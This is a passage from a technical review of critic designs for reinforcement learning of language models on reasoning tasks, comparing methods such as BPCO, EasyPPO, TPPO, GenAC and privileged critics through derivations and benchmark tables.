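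The last change was to the policy's $\lambda$. With a fixed 0.99, the policy learned the training problems fastest, but its AIME 2025 accuracy fell after an early peak. With $\lambda=1$, accuracy did not fall this way, but learning was slower. Length-adaptive GAE with $\alpha=0.4$ gave the best compromise. For an 8,000-token response, it sets $\lambda$ to about 0.9997, which relies much less on the critic than the 0.99 used in the stress test. The stress test therefore shows that the bound and the better targets can prevent collapse, but not that training needs them at the $\lambda$ BPCO ends up using.

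### BPCO on larger tasks

Qi and colleagues addressed that question for the bound in a larger experiment. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,300 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 24,000 tokens. They compared BPCO with two baselines: a critic with decoupled and length-adaptive GAE, normalized advantages and no bound, and Dr. GRPO with 16 responses per prompt. All three methods used DPPO and the same total number of responses. The critic-based methods generated one response per prompt, so each round covered 16 times as many problems as a round of Dr. GRPO.

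BPCO outperformed both baselines in training reward and on AIME 2025. Its critic also had a higher explained variance than the other critic, this time measured against observed rewards. In a version whose critic also saw the reference answer, removing the bound slowed learning and lowered the AIME 2025 score. Restoring normalization made only a modest difference. Qi and colleagues think the effect was modest because the policy was still far from mastering its training problems. This agrees with the example above, where normalization is harmful late in training.

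They also trained two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. On the version that had already learned to reason at length, the baseline critic brought no improvement on AIME 2025 after the first 100 steps, and BPCO did better than both baselines. On the base version, BPCO again beat the baseline critic but only matched Dr. GRPO. In a further test, another language model scored responses to open-ended prompts against a list of criteria. BPCO learned faster than Dr. GRPO, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up.

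These comparisons use the same number of responses but don't equalize total computation, so a method with a critic may need more computation to reach the same score. BPCO also requires rewards with a known range, so it can't be used for some tasks with open-ended scores.

### Responses that reach the length limit

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) traced collapses to a different part of critic training. It began with responses that reach the length limit before the model has given an answer. These normally count as failures, although their reasoning may have been sound, so developers often leave them out of the policy's update.

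Results from training without a critic suggest that leaving out cut-off responses is safest when the length limit is short. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), it stabilized training at short limits, made almost no difference at 24,000 tokens and was harmful at 32,000. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that it also made responses longer at a limit of 20,000 tokens, but not at 8,000. When *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) left out all cut-off responses in training models to program, performance rose quickly and then declined. If most responses reach the limit, leaving them out also leaves little to learn from. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes a run that stalled for this reason, with no warning in the loss, and recommends raising the limit instead.

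With a critic, developers also have to decide whether to leave cut-off responses out of the critic's training. Zhou and colleagues show that if they leave them out of both networks, the policy learns to maximize the wrong quantity. Take a single prompt and treat the whole response as one action. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy finishes its response, and $m$ the average reward of the responses that it finishes. A critic that sees only finished responses learns to predict $m$. The average update of the policy is then

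$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-m)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\mid\text{finished}\big]$$

To see what this maximizes, write $m=N/p$, where $N$ is the sum of probability times reward over all finished responses. The quotient rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta m=\frac{\nabla_\theta N}{p}-m\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p}$$

Since $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, the first fraction is the average of $R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$ over finished responses, and $\nabla_\theta p/p$ is the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$ over the same responses. Together they give exactly the update above. The update therefore moves the policy towards a higher reward among finished responses, and this objective doesn't depend on how many responses the policy finishes.

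Suppose one policy finishes 50% of its responses, with an average reward of 0.6 on those it finishes, and another finishes 90%, with an average of 0.5. If cut-off responses get 0, the average rewards over all responses are 0.30 and 0.45. The objective still gives the first policy a higher score because it averages only over finished responses.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to leave cut-off responses out of the policy's update but keep them in the critic's training. The critic then predicts the true average, $pm$, and the update becomes

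$$\nabla_\theta m+(1-p)\,m\,\nabla_\theta\log p$$

The new term rewards finishing, but too weakly. Without any filtering, the update is proportional to $\nabla_\theta m+m\,\nabla_\theta\log p$, so the new term provides only a fraction $1-p$ of the correct incentive to finish. That fraction is a half when the policy finishes 50% of its responses and a tenth when it finishes 90%.

To compare the three rules, suppose the policy can move gradually between the two policies above, with the reward of finished responses falling in a straight line from 0.6 to 0.5 as the share finished rises. Each rule then pushes it to a different point:

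| Cut-off responses left out of | Share finished | Reward when finished | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and critic | 50% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Policy only | 69% | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Neither | 90% | 0.50 | 0.45 |

By this calculation, leaving nothing out is best, but the calculation does not account for noise. Zhou and colleagues tried all three rules on Qwen3.5-9B, using 200 open-ended programming problems with graded scores and a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they left cut-off responses out of both networks' updates, the reward of finished responses rose as predicted, but the share of cut-off responses approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low. When they left nothing out, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Leaving cut-off responses out of only the policy's update gave the highest overall reward, although the share of cut-off responses surged again and the reward dropped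 near step 160.

On mathematics, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, leaving cut-off responses out of the data for both networks again made them more frequent and performance worse. But filtering only the policy's data was no better than filtering nothing. The two runs made similar gains at first, and then the filtered one collapsed. A proof and two experiments thus support the claim that filtering the critic's data is harmful, while the benefit of filtering the policy's data depends on the task.

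The proof covers whole responses. Zhou and colleagues note that the exact result may not hold at individual tokens, where a filtered critic learns the average reward of each prefix's finished continuations.

### Prompts with noisier rewards

The remaining instability led Zhou and colleagues to look at how unevenly different prompts affect the critic. If $h$ is the critic's internal representation of a prefix and $V$ the prefix's true value, the gradient of the squared error for the last layer is $(V_\phi-R)h$, and its average squared size is

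$$\|h\|^2\Big[(V_\phi-V)^2+\mathrm{Var}(R\mid s)\Big]$$

The first term in brackets is the critic's prediction error and the second is return noise. The noise cancels on average, but in a single batch a prompt with highly variable rewards can outweigh all the others.

Consider a prompt whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.05 and another whose rewards have one of 0.4. The following table gives the term in brackets when the critic makes the same error on both:

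| Critic's error on both prompts | Weighting | Steady prompt (0.05) | Variable prompt (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 0.0125 | 0.17 |
| 0.02 | None | 0.0029 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | Inverse standard deviation | 5.0 | 1.06 |
| 0.02 | Inverse standard deviation | 1.16 | 1.00 |

Without weighting, the variable prompt's figure is about 14 times as large when the critic's error is 0.1 and 55 times as large when it is 0.02, so the imbalance grows as the critic improves. EasyPPO divides each prompt's loss by the standard deviation of its rewards, which makes the noise term 1 for every prompt.

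Zhou and colleagues checked this on 512 responses from each of three points in the programming run. Prompts with more variable rewards produced larger gradients, especially later in training, and the weighting largely removed the pattern. The trend was less uniform in mathematics, and some very large gradients remained in both tasks.

Measuring the standard deviation for every prefix would take a lot of compute, so EasyPPO estimates one per prompt, from 32 responses in programming and 16 in the other tasks. This gives up the critic's ability to work with a single response per prompt. EasyPPO also sets a minimum standard deviation so that a group of responses with identical rewards does not get infinite weight. For rewards of 0 or 1 and groups of 16, the minimum is 0.125, which gives a group with identical rewards about twice the weight of a group with one success.

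Computing the weight from the same responses that train the critic introduces a bias, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. If the policy solves a prompt 10% of the time, all 16 responses fail in about 19% of groups. Those groups appear to have no noise and get the highest weight, so the critic would learn a value of about 0.07 instead of 0.10. This error in the baseline does little harm in EasyPPO, which uses $\lambda=1$, but it could matter with more bootstrapping. With rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is greatest when the policy solves a prompt half the time, so the weighting also gives the least influence to the prompts on which a policy usually has the most to learn.

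### Smaller batches for the critic

EasyPPO's last change concerns gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit and is separate from the clipping of the policy's probability ratios. If one unusual response makes the gradient of a 512-response batch 50 times longer than the limit, clipping divides the whole gradient by 50, including the contributions of the other 511 responses. If the critic instead makes four updates from 128 responses each, the unusual response weakens the contributions of only 127 others.

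When the full batch is split into $M$ smaller batches with a clipping limit of $c$, a single response can change the average clipped gradient by at most $2c/M$. But each smaller batch gives a noisier gradient, with $M$ times the variance of the full batch's. Zhou and colleagues tried between 1 and 16 batches. With more batches, the critic's explained variance rose above zero sooner, but later on it was highest with 4 and 8. EasyPPO uses 4.

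The smaller batches depend on the weighting. The one-batch and four-batch versions of the critic both kept their gains when the weighting was used. Without it, performance dropped and then recovered in the one-batch version, but collapsed and did not recover in the four-batch version.

In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a related problem with gradient clipping within the critic. The critic's last layer is new at the start of training and has small weights $w$. Its gradient is the error times its input $h$, while the gradient passed to the rest of the network is the error times $w$ and so is much smaller. The last layer can therefore push the total gradient norm over the clipping limit, and clipping then shrinks the already small updates to the rest of the network. They chose a different remedy, raising the critic's limit from 1, the value EasyPPO uses, to 10.

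### How stable EasyPPO was

Zhou and colleagues compared EasyPPO with four other methods on three tasks. The programming test was FrontierCS, a set of open-ended algorithm problems. In mathematics they used AIME 2024. In Search-R1, the model answers questions by searching for information over several turns. The table gives each method's best validation score out of 100:

| Method | FrontierCS | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
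|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, cut-off responses left out of the policy's update | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| HL-Gauss PPO | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| VAPO | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

EasyPPO improves on PPO by 1.92, 1.46 and 3.74 points (14.89%, 2.28% and 9.47% in relative terms). The AIME gain is weak evidence of an improvement because it is within the sampling error of about 2 points.

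Best scores also don't show the main result, which is that every method except EasyPPO later collapsed on at least one task. On Search-R1, the scores of PPO, PPO with filtering and VAPO fell to nearly zero on all seven test sets. The policy's clipping rule probably didn't cause the collapses, because Zhou and colleagues made only one policy update from each batch.

The critic in HL-Gauss PPO, from *Start Classifying* (2026), spreads probability over 101 possible values and predicts the mean of that distribution. In that paper, HL-Gauss PPO beat PPO on five mathematics tests, averaging 18.74 against 15.88. In Zhou and colleagues' runs on FrontierCS, the critic's explained variance came near 1 only after the policy had collapsed, perhaps because a policy that nearly always fails is easy to predict. On Search-R1, it stayed positive while performance declined. Explained variance can therefore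 be positive or even high during a failure, even when the target is the observed reward. HL-Gauss predictions cannot go far outside the range of the reward, so these runs also suggest that a bound like BPCO's is not enough by itself to prevent collapse.

The result for VAPO is less informative because Zhou and colleagues tested it without its additional loss on correct examples, which they left out to focus on the PPO updates. That loss is the part of the method that applies the outcome directly to a response's early tokens. Removing it lowered the score by only 6 points in *VAPO*'s own ablation, so its absence may not explain the collapses, but the full method might have been more stable.

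The main comparison has only one run per method and task, which is a serious weakness in a study of stability. Zhou and colleagues repeated the FrontierCS experiment with three differently initialized critics for both EasyPPO and PPO with filtering of the policy's update. Two of the three PPO runs with filtering collapsed, while none of the EasyPPO runs did. If the two methods were equally prone to collapse, and two of the six runs collapsed, there would be a one in five chance that both were PPO runs with filtering.

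Zhou and colleagues did not include BPCO in their comparison, and Qi and colleagues' tests predate EasyPPO. Both methods train the critic on observed rewards, but they would be awkward to combine in full because EasyPPO's weights require a group of responses to each prompt, and BPCO gains its efficiency mainly by generating only one.

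## Trials of redesigned critics

The repairs described so far keep the critic's basic design, in which one network, usually about as large as the policy, reads a prefix, outputs a single number and trains at every token. Several groups have changed this design and trained policies with the new critics. Most report better policies, but it is harder to tell whether more accurate critics caused the improvement.

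### Training the critic at a few tokens

Li and colleagues attributed value flattening partly to training the critic at every token. Their method, SP³O, applies the critic's loss only 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through a response. Responses of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth point at 95%. The critic still predicts a value for every token, and the policy's update stays the same.

They trained two policies on DAPO-Math-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, with $\lambda=1$ and eight responses per prompt. The scores are average percentages:

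| Model | Tests | Before training | PPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Seven in mathematics | 17.95 | 37.60 | 45.57 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Six in other subjects | 19.26 | 51.95 | 59.28 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Seven in mathematics | 23.58 | 48.50 | 50.51 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Six in other subjects | 38.21 | 64.38 | 66.37 |

SP³O's lead in mathematics was 8 points on the smaller model and 2 on the larger one. Its critic also followed the sampled values more closely than PPO's. The critic's squared error, after subtracting each response's average, was 36% lower at the 30% point, 11% lower at 60% and 21% lower at 90%. The critic was trained at these points, so the results don't show how accurate it was between them.

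Placing the points at 20%, 50% and 80% of each response gave a mathematics score of 44.65, while choosing three random tokens gave 36.59, slightly below plain PPO. Li and colleagues suggest that well-spaced points avoid repeated updates on nearly identical prefixes, but random points are rarely close together. If the researchers drew them uniformly at random from the whole response, the closest two would be an eighth of its length apart on average, or 500 tokens in a 4,000-token response.

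A simpler explanation is that random points don't change what the critic learns. Over many responses they sample every position equally, so the average loss is about the same as when training at every token, but noisier. With fixed points, the critic learns something different because it never trains on the first 20% or 30% of a response, where the outcome is usually least certain. A run with fixed points that include the beginning would help decide between these explanations.

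Training reward also depended on the number of points. It was highest with three, fairly high with four or eight, and about the same as PPO's with 16 or 64. Leaving out the extra point at 95% lowered the mathematics score from 45.57 to 44.10 and raised the share of repetitive responses from 1.12% to 18.33%.

### Adding up evidence token by token

TPPO changes how the critic builds its prediction. When rewards are 0 or 1, a prefix's value is its probability of success, and each new token is evidence about that probability. By Bayes' rule,

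$$V(s_{t+1})=V(s_t)\,\frac{P(y_t\mid s_t,R=1)}{P(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $P(y_t\mid s_t,R=1)$ is the token's probability among continuations that go on to succeed. The probability of failure, $1-V$, follows the same rule with $R=0$. Dividing one equation by the other cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})}=\log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)}+\log\frac{P(y_t\mid s_t,R=1)}{P(y_t\mid s_t,R=0)}$$

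In the three-step example from the beginning, the useful substitution raises the value from 0.5 to 0.75, so the odds of success go from 1 to 3. The policy therefore writes this substitution three times as often in successful attempts as in failed ones, and the log-odds rise by $\log 3=1.10$. The algebra slip takes the odds from 3 to 1/3, which lowers the log-odds by 2.20. The changes sum to −1.10, which corresponds to the correct value of 0.25.

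Wang and colleagues designed a critic that outputs one number per token, adds up these numbers and converts the sum into a probability with the logistic function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$:

$$V_\phi(s_t)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t}f_\phi(s_i)\Big)$$

This doesn't restrict the values that the critic can represent, because any sequence of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 can be written as such a sum. It changes how the critic learns. TPPO trains with the cross-entropy loss, $-R\log V_\phi-(1-R)\log(1-V_\phi)$, averaged over the response. The gradient for the output at token $i$ is then

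$$\frac1T\sum_{t=i}^{T}\big(V_\phi(s_t)-R\big)$$

so each output learns from the errors at its own token and all later ones. In an ordinary critic, it learns only from the error at its own token. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, nothing guarantees that the outputs will match the true evidence in each token.

Under the formula, the critic's first output should represent the difficulty of the prompt, but it did not learn to do so. It averaged −0.027 with a standard deviation of 0.005, so the critic gave nearly every prompt a starting value of 0.49. Later outputs averaged −0.00054, which alone would lower the value to 0.36 after 1,000 tokens and to 0.10 after 4,000. A version with separate weights for the first output gave prompts more varied starting values, but its training was less stable.

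The policies nevertheless improved considerably. These are average scores on the seven mathematics tests that Li and colleagues also used:

| Model | Responses per prompt | PPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8 | 34.6 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8 | 37.5 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1 | 37.4 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 54.0 | 64.1 |

The gain was smaller on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model from another family, from 16.3 to 19.9. Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B on scientific programming, where TPPO beat PPO by an average of 7 points on five tests. The largest difference was on LiveCodeBench, where TPPO scored 73.1 and PPO scored 57.6. The model had scored 61.9 before this training, so more than a quarter of the difference comes from PPO making the model worse.

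TPPO's gains come from both the sum and the cross-entropy loss. An ordinary critic with cross-entropy did better than one with squared error, but not as well as TPPO. TPPO with squared error deteriorated early. One likely reason is that the gradient of the squared error through the logistic function contains the factor $V_\phi(1-V_\phi)$. If the critic predicts 0.99 and the response fails, this factor is about 0.01, so the update barely corrects the prediction.

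### A critic that reasons in words

Shan and colleagues argue that an ordinary critic may be unable to compute some values, however well it is trained. It reads a prefix in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential calculations. Complexity theorists have shown that such networks, with limited numerical precision, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. Theorists have also constructed decision problems whose exact values are as hard to compute as anything in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Most theorists believe TC⁰ is smaller than P. If so, a larger network of the same kind still couldn't compute all of these values, but a network that writes out intermediate steps could.

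The theorem covers exact values under the best possible policy, in problems built to be hard. A critic used in training needs only approximate values for the current policy on ordinary problems. The theorem also allows the critic's written reasoning to grow with the size of the problem, but in practice the critic wrote about 300 tokens to assess responses that averaged 2,048. The argument therefore shows that one-pass critics have a limit, but not that this limit causes their errors in mathematics.

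Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC) uses a critic that reads the problem and a partial solution, reasons about them in words, and gives the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10. It does this once per segment of about 120 tokens. The critic's instructions also include the policy's size and recent average reward, because a stronger policy is more likely to succeed from the same partial solution.

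The critic first learns the format from reasoning written by GPT-5. It then trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward of $1-(R-\hat v)^2$ for a prediction $\hat v$. On average, this reward is highest when the prediction equals the true value, which is also where an ordinary critic's squared error is lowest. Using whole-number scores reduces accuracy only slightly, since rounding to the nearest tenth adds at most 0.0025 to the squared error.

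To compare the designs, Shan and colleagues froze Qwen3-8B-Base as the policy and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size. Ordinary critics had similar errors at every size, and results varied sharply between runs. Generative critics were more accurate at every size, improved as they grew and varied less. The following table gives mean squared errors against sampled values. Only DeepScaleR is the source of the training problems:

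| Problems | Ordinary critic | Generative critic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| MATH500 | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
| GPQA (science) | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

Part of this advantage comes from the information about the policy rather than from reasoning. Without that information, the generative critic's error in a similar test on DeepScaleR rose from 0.051 to 0.058, which is roughly half of its lead over the ordinary critic. GPT-5 had an error of 0.129 even with the information, so skill at mathematics is evidently not enough to predict how a particular weaker model will do.

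Another test is closer to what training requires, because the critic must compare alternative next segments. With two alternatives, the ordinary critic picked the better one 60.4% of the time and the generative critic 71.1%. With eight, where guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, they scored 20.4% and 33.2%.

The policy improved less than these results might suggest. GenAC averaged 51.90 on six mathematics tests, while three runs of VC-PPO, which has an ordinary pretrained critic, averaged 50.39, 50.93 and 51.23. Shan and colleagues consider GenAC clearly better, but they ran it only once, and its one-point lead over VC-PPO's average is weak evidence when the VC-PPO runs differ by as much as 0.84. Nearly all of the lead comes from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and the two methods scored within half a point of each other on the other four tests. GenAC's lead was still growing when training ended,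 so a longer run might have shown a clearer difference.

GenAC also takes more computation than PPO. By the usual approximations, a network with $P$ parameters needs $2P$ operations to generate or read a token and $6P$ to train on it. In units of $P$ operations per response token, the policy needs 10 and an ordinary critic adds 8, for a total of 18. A generative critic processes the response plus about 300 tokens of its own for every 120 tokens of response, which is 3.5 times as many tokens as an ordinary critic processes. The total is then $10+8\times3.5=38$, about 2.1 times PPO's. With 10 assessments of a 4,000-token response instead of 33, the total would be 24, a third more than PPO's. Shan and colleagues calculated this reduction but didn't train a policy this way.

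### Several small critics

Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, instead made critics smaller. A critic with 0.6 billion parameters was useful for training a policy with 8 billion, though less so than a full-sized critic. Averaging two small critics barely helped at first, because both started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data, and so made nearly the same predictions.

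AsyPPO divides the responses to each prompt between two critics, so both train on every prompt but on different responses. Averaging their value estimates partly cancels their separate errors, but any error they share remains.

AsyPPO also uses the disagreement between the critics to change the policy's update. It ignores the advantages of the 20% of tokens where the critics agree most, on the theory that little is left to learn from them. It also adds an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varied choices, but not on the 20% of tokens where the critics disagree most. Liu and colleagues found that these tokens are often adverbs and interjections that don't affect the reasoning.

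After training on 5,000 problems, AsyPPO beat PPO by more than 6% on Qwen3-4B-Base and by about 3% on the 8B and 14B models. It also reduced peak memory use by 20% and shortened each training step of roughly 800 seconds by about 20 seconds. On the 14B policy, a single critic with 1.7 billion parameters failed, but two worked. Adding more critics brought no comparable gain, while larger critics kept improving the results.

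These gains are weak evidence that the values were better. In a test on the 4B model, ignoring the tokens on which the critics agreed most added about 6 points by itself, and this step changes the policy's update rather than the critic. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two critics can make the same mistake.

The step may work for a different reason from the one Liu and colleagues give. Critics are likely to agree where success is almost certain. A rare failure there produces an advantage close to −1 on tokens to which the policy assigns high probability, and *Rethinking the Trust Region* found that heavy penalties on such tokens can cause collapse. The step removes these penalties by ignoring the tokens. Removing them matters more in AsyPPO than in most methods because AsyPPO trains on each batch four times.

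### Critics that see the answer

A critic is needed only during training, so it can read information that the policy must not have. Venkatraman and colleagues call this a privileged value function. As noted earlier, the extra information $z$ adds no bias at $\lambda=1$ if it is independent of the next token given the prefix:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(s_t,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\mid s_t\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[b(s_t,z)\mid s_t\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\mid s_t\big]=0$$

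Independence lets us split the average into two factors, the second of which is always zero. A reference answer meets this independence condition, as do other responses to the same prompt and their rewards. If the critic were given the reward of the response it is evaluating, it would predict that reward exactly, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing.

Giving a critic the reference answer can make a prefix's value much easier to estimate, though it doesn't change the true value. To judge a half-filled Sudoku, an ordinary critic has to work out whether the entries can lead to a solution, while a critic that has the solved grid only has to compare the entries with it.

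Venkatraman and colleagues tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model with $\lambda=1$. Their ordinary and privileged critics had the same architecture, training settings and computing resources, and differed only in what they read:

| Task | Responses per prompt | What the privileged critic also read |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym (short puzzles) | 1 | The correct answer |
| Reasoning Gym | 8 | The correct answer |
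| CodeIO (predicting a program's input or output) | 4 | The other three responses and their rewards |
| Sudoku, one cell per turn | 4 | The solved grid |

The privileged critic led to a higher final training reward than the ordinary one in all four experiments, each repeated with two or three random seeds. It also explained more of the variance in observed rewards. Both differences were largest on Sudoku and smallest on Reasoning Gym with eight responses. These rewards come from training tasks, so they show faster or better learning but not how well it carries over to new problems.

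Qi and colleagues tested versions of BPCO whose critic saw extra information. On their small set of 1,460 problems, a critic that saw the reference answers had a higher explained variance than the ordinary critic, and the training reward rose faster. Accuracy on AIME 2025 also rose faster at first, but it peaked and began to fall earlier. The policy never saw the answers, so it could not have copied them. The earlier decline probably happened because the policy learned faster from a set that it would have overfitted anyway, after about a thousand attempts at each problem.

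On about 40,300 problems, this early decline was no longer a concern. Reference answers improved training speed, explained variance and AIME 2025 accuracy. Full solutions helped a little, even though only about 7,300 problems had them. On open-ended prompts, where another model scored responses against a rubric, showing the rubric to the critic raised its explained variance but did not improve the policy. Qi and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple to benefit.

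Privileged information is not always available, so Venkatraman and colleagues also propose TETHER, which blends an ordinary critic with a group average:

$$b=(1-\rho)\,B+\rho\,V_\phi(s_t)$$

Here $B$ is the average reward of the other responses to the prompt. Training starts with $\rho=0$, then adjusts $\rho$ to the value that best predicted the rewards in earlier batches. It never uses the current batch, because doing so would break the independence condition.

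Blending the critic's estimate with the average reward of other responses can be more accurate than using either alone. For a problem with a value of 0.5, the average of seven other responses has a typical error of 0.19 at the start of a response. If the critic's typical error is 0.16 and the two errors are unrelated, the best blend gives the critic a weight of $\rho=0.58$ and has an error of 0.12. TETHER did better than the ordinary critic on all four tasks in its trial. On Sudoku, it finished with its largest weight on the critic, even though training with that critic alone had gone badly. Venkatraman and colleagues think the critic became accurate too late, after its early errors had held the policy back.

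### Values learned in advance or read from the policy

*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* applies a related idea to training on human preferences. Developers normally train a reward model on people's choices between answers, then train a critic on the reward model's scores. The paper's method, Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO), trains a value model directly on the same choices, freezes it and uses it as the critic. Because the preference data is fixed, the critic would have no new human judgments to learn from in later training. On three tests of general assistance, DVPO matched or beat established methods.

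A frozen critic can't drift or become unstable, but the true values change as the policy improves. If the final reward still enters the update at $\lambda=1$, outdated values only add noise. If the frozen model provides the whole signal, the policy may learn to exploit its errors, as it can with a reward model.

POISE (2026) avoids a separate large critic by estimating values from the policy's internal states. The policy already computes these states when it writes a response, so the estimates can require little extra compute. At $\lambda=1$, the estimates add no bias if they use only states that don't depend on the next token.

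### Do better critics produce better policies?

With the policy held fixed, TPPO's critic predicted the direction of changes in value with 52.7% accuracy, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic trained with cross-entropy. The improvement is probably real, since it is a little over twice its standard error. Although it is small, the policies trained with TPPO scored 7 to 10 points higher on the Qwen models.

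Noise reduction seems too small an effect to explain TPPO's gain. At $\lambda=1$, most of the noise in the signal is return noise, which a better critic can't reduce. Given the average critic error that Chen and colleagues measured, even an exact critic would lower total noise by only about a tenth. In Shan and colleagues' test on DeepScaleR, the generative critic's squared error was 0.0135 lower than the ordinary critic's. If return noise averages 0.1 to 0.2, that lowers total noise by 5% to 8%, about as much as a slightly larger batch would. A reduction of this size is in proportion to GenAC's one-point lead but too small for TPPO's.

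Wang and colleagues also report that from update 200 onwards, TPPO's advantages had the right sign 15 to 20 points more often than PPO's. This is weak evidence of how well the critic tracks values. For any prediction strictly between 0 and 1, $R-V_\phi$ is positive if the reward is 1 and negative if it is 0. The reference advantage has the same sign unless all 128 continuations got the same reward as the response, in which case it is zero and any such prediction counts as wrong. The score therefore depends mainly on how many prefixes still had an uncertain outcome.

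The intervals in which the sampled value changed give a rough count of such prefixes, because a value that stays exactly the same is usually stuck at 0 or 1. TPPO's lead over PPO is almost the same on both measures:

| Policy update | Lead in correct signs | Lead in share of intervals with a change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 15.3 | 13.8 |
| 300 | 16.6 | 14.8 |
| 400 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
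| 500 | 19.4 | 18.9 |

So the lead mostly reflects a difference between the policies. PPO's responses were more often certain to succeed or fail long before they ended.

That difference may help explain the gain. Wang and colleagues found that with TPPO, entropy declined more slowly and the policy's gradients were smaller. A policy that keeps trying different approaches has more to learn from. TPPO's critic could have this effect without tracking individual steps, perhaps because its predictions stay between 0 and 1 or drift down as a response gets longer. In theory, such features of a baseline cancel in the average update, but they can still affect the policy through PPO's clipping rule.

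Direction accuracy may also fail to capture what improved. It weights large and tiny falls in value equally and does not measure whether the overall level is right. On AIME problems, the critic trained with TPPO was closer to the sampled values than PPO's at every position tested. Small improvements can also build up, since a better policy produces better responses for the policy and the critic to learn from. During training, TPPO's lead in direction accuracy grew to between 3.9 and 6.8 points, although each critic was tested on its own policy's responses.

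Finally, the baseline may have been weak. Three of the papers trained Qwen3-8B-Base and tested it on the same six mathematics tests, so their averages can be put side by side. Shan and colleagues' figures for GRPO and the ordinary critic are averages of three runs:

| Trial | GRPO | Ordinary critic | Redesigned critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (SP³O) | 52.1 | 52.7 | 54.4 |
| Shan and colleagues (GenAC) | 50.0 | 50.9 | 51.9 |
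| Wang and colleagues (TPPO) | 43.4 | 41.9 | 50.1 |

The training problems and some settings differed between trials, so small differences between rows mean little. But TPPO's score is lower than the ordinary critics' scores in the other two trials. The largest gain from a redesigned critic came in the trial where ordinary training had done worst. SP³O's gain was likewise much larger on the 4B model, where PPO had done worse than GRPO, than on the 8B model. A redesigned critic may therefore be preventing a failure that good settings would also have prevented.

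The privileged critics provide the best evidence that accuracy itself matters, because the two versions differed only in the critic's input. Kazemnejad and colleagues' results with sampled values also support this, though they used the values to credit each step directly instead of as a baseline. The rubric experiment is a counterexample, because a more accurate critic did not lead to a better policy.

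A more decisive experiment would train the same critics in every run and vary only the baseline that the policy receives. One group of runs would use the ordinary critic's predictions, and a second would use TPPO's. A third would replace each TPPO prediction with TPPO's average prediction at the same token position in other responses to the same prompt. This would keep the level, range and drift of TPPO's values but remove everything specific to the response. A fourth would use sampled values, which are close to exact.

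If tracking individual steps causes the gain, the third group should do no better than ordinary PPO, and the fourth should do at least as well as TPPO. If the third group does as well as TPPO, the gain comes from the level, range or drift of the values. If the fourth does no better than ordinary PPO, accuracy hardly matters at $\lambda=1$, and the researchers should repeat the comparison at a lower $\lambda$, where the critic's errors affect the direction of the update. Each group would need several runs, and the responses would have to be short to limit the compute needed for the sampled values.

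## Training on wrong or noisy rewards

Most of the experiments so far used problems whose answers a program can check, so nearly all the scores were correct. In other settings, a checker may reject a correct answer because of its format, or a learned reward model may favour long answers. The critic learns from the same scores, so it can correct them only if the errors differ in some way from the real signal, as random errors do but systematic errors often don't.

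### Random errors

Suppose a checker flips each reward of 0 or 1 with probability $p$, whatever the response says. From a prefix with true value $V$, the policy gets a 1 if it succeeds and the checker is right, or if it fails and the checker is wrong. The critic therefore learns

$$\tilde V=(1-p)V+p(1-V)=(1-2p)V+p$$

At $p=0.2$, true values of 0.25 and 0.75 become 0.35 and 0.65. The gap between them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3 but keeps its sign. Every advantage shrinks by the same factor, so the average update still points in the right direction as long as $p$ is below 0.5.

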